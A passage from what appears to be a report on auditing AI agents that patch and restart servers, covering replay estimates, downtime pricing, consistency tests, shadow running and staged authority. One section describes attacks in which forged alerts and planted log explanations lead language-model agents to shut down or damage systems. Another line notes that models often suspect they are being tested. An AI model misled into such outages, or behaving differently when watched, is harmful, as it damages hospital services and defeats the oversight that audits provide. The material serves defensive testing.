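Against the guided attacker, doing nothing beat every automated defender. Simulated employees doing routine work, such as sending emails, opening files and using remote desktops, set off false alerts that roughly doubled the agents' losses. Five experienced people using the same two actions did much better than the agents, but the comparison is rough because the group was so small.

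The results also depend on how much an intrusion counts relative to an outage. Against the guided attacker with no users, the best agent would have beaten doing nothing if attack damage had counted about 1.25 times as much. With users, the multiplier would have had to be about 3.4. The paper puts the figure at roughly 30% more, which fits only the case without users. Operators should calculate this break-even point for their own agents, because they may know whether an intrusion should count twice or ten times the assumed amount even if they can't give an exact figure.

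None of these agents installed patches, and the exercise network was not a hospital's. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which describes the training simulator, acknowledges that simulation cannot fully determine how agents will perform on their target network. A good score is a reason to continue testing and a bad one is a reason to stop, especially if the agent scores worse than it would by doing nothing.

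### Replaying past decisions

The operator's own records avoid the problem of an unrealistic network. Off-policy evaluation uses decisions made under an old policy, here the staff's, to estimate how a new one would have done. It needs each past situation, the action taken, the loss that followed, and the probability with which staff chose that action. The usual estimate is the average, over all records, of

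(new policy's chance of the action / staff's chance of the action) × recorded loss

Suppose that a hospital's log covers 1,000 similar flaws. Staff patched at once in 20% of cases, with an average loss of $4,000, and waited until Sunday in the rest, with an average loss of $6,000. Their overall average was $5,600. A new policy would patch at once 90% of the time. Each record of immediate patching gets a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each record of waiting gets 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The estimated loss is

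0.2 × 4.5 × $4,000 + 0.8 × 0.125 × $6,000 = $4,200

This estimate is right only if the log contains everything that affected both the choice and the loss. If staff patched at once mainly when a ward was quiet and nobody recorded that, the estimate will understate the new policy's losses, because wards will not always be quiet when it patches.

The estimate fails for actions that staff never took. Suppose staff always waited until Sunday, but the new policy would restart the server at noon in 90% of cases. The log contains no noon restarts, so the estimate includes losses only from the 10% of cases in which the policy would also wait, which gives 0.1 × $6,000 = $600. The policy looks excellent because the calculation assigns zero loss to every noon restart.

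*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the average error equals minus the expected reward from the untried actions, so more records of the same kind don't help. It compares three remedies: forbidding untried actions, filling the gaps with predicted results, and considering only policies that seldom use untried actions. It finds the last particularly effective. A remediation audit can apply the same idea by reporting the share of the new policy's decisions that fall outside the records. In the noon example that share is 90%, which is too high for anyone to use the $600 figure.

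Many operators follow fixed rules, such as patching immediately if a flaw's CVSS score is at least 9.0 and waiting otherwise. Under such a rule, the records never show both actions in the same situation. Comparing flaws that score 8.9 with flaws that score 9.0 gives some evidence of how the actions compare near the threshold, since those flaws are otherwise much alike, but it gives little evidence about flaws that score 6. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) develops an estimator that also works with records from rule-based policies.

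### Attacks that never happened

Replay also has a problem when a policy chooses how long to wait. *Sayer* (Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues, 2021) studied how long Microsoft's Azure cloud should wait for an unresponsive machine before rebooting it. If the system waits ten minutes, its log also shows what would have happened with a three-minute wait. If it reboots after three minutes, nobody learns whether the machine would have recovered in the fourth. Estimates of a new policy's cost based on these one-sided records were off by 9%, and adding more data did not remove the error.

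Patching records are one-sided in the same way. If staff left a flaw open for eight days without an attack, an auditor knows that no attack would have come during a three-day wait either. But if staff patched on day three, the log doesn't show whether an attacker would have broken in on day six. The log records the downtime each patch caused, but not whether the patch prevented an intrusion. An agent judged on such a log will tend to learn that patching isn't worth the downtime.

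Rare attacks make this worse. At a hazard λ of 0.00005 a day, 200 waits of eight days would produce an average of 0.08 successful attacks, so about 92% of such logs would contain none, and waiting would look harmless in replay. The auditor should count λ × L for each day of exposure instead of recorded intrusions, as in the reward function that penalizes risk before an attack. Failed attacks on patched servers and attacks on bait machines can help check λ.

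Lécuyer and colleagues fill the gaps by having the system sometimes choose at random and record the probability of each choice. Azure already waited the full ten minutes in 35% of cases for this purpose. A hospital shouldn't leave dangerous flaws open at random, but it can randomise between two acceptable nights for patching unimportant machines. The method also assumes that one decision doesn't affect the next, which is reasonable for rebooting separate machines but not for patching, because an intruder on one unpatched server can attack its neighbours.

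Replay also assumes that attackers would have behaved the same way under the new policy. The simulated patching game described earlier showed that this assumption can reverse a ranking.

### Finding the implied price of downtime

An auditor can infer how much weight an agent gives to downtime from its choices, even if that weight is never stated. To do this, the auditor gives the agent pairs of cases that differ in one number.

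An auditor can estimate the value an agent places on downtime by varying how long a patch would interrupt service. Suppose a flaw costs $1,000 a day in expected attack losses. The server will be offline for other work in five days, and patching it then would cause no extra downtime. The risk of a faulty patch is the same now or then, so waiting costs $5,000 in expected attack losses. The auditor increases the interruption from patching now, one minute at a time. If the agent patches now when the interruption is 20 minutes or less and waits when it is longer, it values downtime at about $5,000 / 20 = $250 a minute.

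The operator can compare the agent's implied value for a minute of service with its own. If the operator values a minute at $50 and leaving the flaw open carries $5,000 of risk, the agent should accept an immediate interruption of up to 100 minutes. An agent that values a minute at $250 will leave the flaw open when the interruption would last between 20 and 100 minutes, even though the operator would choose to patch. For a 25-minute patch, that agent accepts $5,000 of risk to save service the operator values at $1,250.

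A single switching point doesn't establish how much downtime the agent accepts per unit of hazard. If the auditor doubles the hazard, the switching point should move from 20 minutes of interruption to 40. If it stays at 20, the agent is following a rule about 20-minute interruptions and has no consistent rate for trading downtime against hazard. That rate should also change with the service and the time of day.

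A language model may answer the same case differently each time, so the auditor can run each case 20 times and record the length of downtime at which the agent patches immediately in half of the runs. If the agent has a downtime budget, the auditor should include the remaining budget in every case, because each minute of downtime matters more as the budget runs out.

The calculation also depends on the agent using the stated risk. If the agent treats the flaw as twice as dangerous as stated, its price is $500 a minute, not $250. The auditor should therefore test the agent's risk estimates separately, using old flaws whose later history the agent has not seen. Even then, a price calculated from written cases may not match how the agent acts on a real server.

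### Consistency tests

Some mistakes are visible without knowing the right price. The auditor changes one detail and checks whether the decision moves in an acceptable direction.

| Change | Acceptable response |
|---|---|
| Raise the hazard | The same delay or a shorter one |
| Raise the loss from an intrusion | The same delay or a shorter one |
| Make an immediate restart longer, but not a later one | The same delay or a longer one |
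| Give the server a working standby | The same delay or a shorter one |
| Write "half an hour" instead of "30 minutes" | The same decision |
| List the options in another order | The same decision |
| Remove an option the agent had rejected | The same decision |

Other things equal, a higher hazard should never lengthen the delay. In the timing formula, a higher λ raises the expected harm from each day of waiting and leaves the benefit unchanged. An agent that waits three days at a hazard of 0.001 and five days at 0.002 is therefore wrong in at least one case, whatever the operator's priorities.

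In real incidents, other factors often change along with the hazard. For example, if the hazard rises because someone has found signs of an intruder, staff may need to copy the server's memory before restarting it, so a short delay is reasonable. The cases should state such details so that the auditor doesn't count a sensible decision as an error.

A program can generate thousands of these pairs and list the failures. It should include values near the points where decisions change, since an agent may behave sensibly at very low and very high hazards but erratically between them. Consistency tests can show that a policy is inconsistent, but an agent that patches everything immediately passes every test in the table, so the price test is still needed to find policies that are consistent but wrong.

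### Attacks that make the agent cause the outage

An attacker who can't break into a hospital's servers may still be able to make the hospital's agent shut them down. The agent looks for attacks in material that comes partly from attackers, such as logs and web requests. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) lists this self-inflicted denial of service as one of an attacker's main goals.

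*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) studied attackers who misled a defender trained by reinforcement learning by making healthy machines look compromised and compromised ones look healthy. More recently, *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues) automated an attack on language-model agents that run IT systems. The attack, which requires no prior knowledge of the target, sends requests that cause errors and put a plausible but false explanation in the logs. The agent then tries to fix the supposed problem and damages the system. A defence that removes user-supplied text from the logs reliably blocked the attack without affecting the agents' normal work.

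Filters that look for hidden instructions can also help. Koutidis and colleagues tested one on 200 malicious inputs and 1,000 ordinary log lines. It caught 94.5% of the malicious inputs, compared with 25% for the language model alone, and wrongly blocked one ordinary line. Three quarters of the malicious inputs came from general collections of harmful requests, so the result is weak evidence of how the filter would handle false alerts that contain no instructions. For example, a burst of real failed logins could mislead an agent even if the log lines contained no suspicious text.

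The system also limits the model to a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or stopping a process, and ordinary software checks the format of each address or file name. This prevents an attacker from inserting a new command, but it doesn't prevent harmful use of a permitted one. The agent could still block the hospital's own records server, because that address is correctly formatted too. The software therefore needs a list of machines that the agent must never block.

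The auditor should forge alerts about healthy machines and count the minutes of downtime the agent causes. If one alert in five leads to a five-minute restart, 500 forged alerts a day would cause 500 minutes of downtime. A limit of three restarts a night would cut that to 15 minutes. But an attacker could use up the three restarts with false alerts before starting a real attack, so the auditor should also test that sequence.

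The test should also include honest mistakes, such as an outdated runbook and a ticket that names the wrong server. According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), benchmarks with only clean, authoritative incident descriptions are likely to overstate how safely agents can act alone. The scoring should penalise an unsafe action even if the agent diagnosed the problem correctly.

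An attacker may also control part of the agent itself. Burbano's *WIP* analyses how such an attacker could steer the defences, which can help operators decide which components most need protection. Auditors can test this in practice by giving an attacker control of one of the agent's data sources at a time and measuring the damage. These exercises can't cover attacks nobody has thought of, so limits on restarts should stay in place after the agent has passed.

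### Shadow running and limited authority

In shadow running, the agent receives live data and records what it would do while staff make the real decisions. This tests the agent on the operator's actual network, including its odd dependencies and false alerts. It may also show the agent's behavior more accurately than invented cases do, since models often suspect they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

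Suppose the agent and the staff agree on 340 of 400 decisions in three months. The people who run the affected services should review the 60 disagreements without knowing which choice was the agent's, because the staff will have been wrong in some cases. The auditor can also look up how many people were using a server when the agent would have restarted it.

Shadow running doesn't reveal the consequences of actions that nobody carried out. If the agent chooses to restart the records server on Monday but staff wait until Thursday, nobody learns whether the Monday restart would have failed. The agent also never has to deal with its own mistakes, such as a rollback that leaves two servers with different versions of a database.

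The operator can find out by giving the agent authority in stages:

1. The agent changes test machines and adds approved blocking rules.
2. It restarts servers with a working standby, at night.
3. It restarts servers without a standby, with a person's approval.
4. It makes urgent restarts on its own, within a limit on how many machines it can affect.

In the second stage, the operator can randomly assign similar servers to the agent or the staff and compare downtime and exposure. Lécuyer and colleagues call this kind of live comparison the gold standard for cloud systems. It is inefficient because it tests only the policies that are running. A hospital should attempt it only where a failure would do little harm.

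Each stage needs written conditions for advancing and for moving back before it begins. Otherwise, a manager under pressure from a patch deadline may decide that two weeks without incident are enough to advance.

### How much a clean record proves

If a policy causes a disaster at a rate r per trial, the chance of n independent trials without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, makes that chance 5%. Solving for r gives, approximately, the rule of thumb used earlier for correlated faults:

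r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 300 restarts without a disaster, the disaster rate could still be as high as 1%. If a disaster would cost $500,000, the expected loss could be as much as $5,000 per restart. The true figure may be far lower, but 300 restarts are too few to establish that.

To show that fewer than one in 10,000 restarts goes wrong, an operator would need about 30,000 clean restarts. A hospital that makes 20 risky restarts a month would need 125 years to reach that number. The same limit applies to VulnGym, where the APT41 attacker never succeeded on the second network layout in 100 simulated years against a strong team that patched important machines first. The attacker's true success rate in that simulation could still be as high as 3%, before allowing for any difference from a real network.

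The trials also have to be independent. If an agent installs one patch on 1,000 identical machines in a night, that is 1,000 trials for faults that occur at random, but only one for a defect that would crash every machine. Three months of quiet traffic are also weak evidence of how the agent will perform on a payday or during a heatwave. The count restarts with a new version of the model or a substantial change to its instructions. Even retraining with the same reward can produce a different policy, which is why Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents for each setting.

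No practical test can establish that an agent will almost never delete a database and its backups, so the operator has to use permissions to make that action impossible. Testing is more useful for moderate failures, such as unnecessary restarts, that happen often enough to measure.

### What current rules require

Existing rules require some of this evidence, mostly about individual changes. NERC's CIP-010 requires some grid operators to test changes before making them. NIST's patch-management guide, SP 800-40, recommends testing patches before deployment, but it is not law. Koutidis and colleagues report that, for industrial control systems, NIST SP 800-82 limits automated containment to actions that operators have vetted, and that the IEC 62443 standards follow the same principle.

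The EU's AI Act sets requirements for risk management, logging and human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes safety components of critical infrastructure. Its preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so many remediation agents probably fall outside that category. CISA's directive sets deadlines for federal agencies but includes no guidance on testing an agent used to meet them.

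None of these rules requires an operator to measure how much weight an agent's choices give to downtime, or how the agent responds to forged alerts. An operator could comply with all of them and still not know how its agent will choose between causing an outage and leaving a known vulnerability open. Customers, insurers and boards can ask for these measurements without waiting for regulators.

### What belongs in the audit file

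A usable audit file lets someone outside the team repeat the tests and disagree with the conclusions. It should contain:

- the exact versions of the model, instructions, tools and permissions, with any reward function;
- the operator's price of downtime for each service, its ranges for λ and L, and the name of the person who approved them;
- simulation settings and results, including the results of doing nothing and of patching everything at once;
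- replay estimates, with the share of the agent's decisions that have no match in the records;
- the implied prices, the cases behind them, and every failed consistency test;
- the minutes of downtime that forged alerts caused;
- disagreements during shadow running and the reviewers' judgements;
- the number of independent trials for each kind of disaster, with the 3/n limit if none occurred;
- the limits on the agent's authority, and the events that will reduce it or require new tests.

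After deployment, the agent's software should add a record of each decision to the file, including what the agent observed, the options it considered, its estimates, the action and the result. If the agent chose at random, the software should also record the probability of that choice so that an auditor can use the decision in replay. The agent's written explanation is worth keeping, but the auditor should check it against the commands that ran.

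Complete logs can become expensive to store. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, labels and hashes (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed), with pointers to the full data. It also describes a system that splits a diagnosis into four logged stages, so that engineers can find the stage that failed, correct it and rerun the work from there. If a patch brought down a records server, they could tell whether the agent had underestimated the chance of a fault, missed a dependency or undervalued the service. The agent should be able to add to the logs but not change existing entries.
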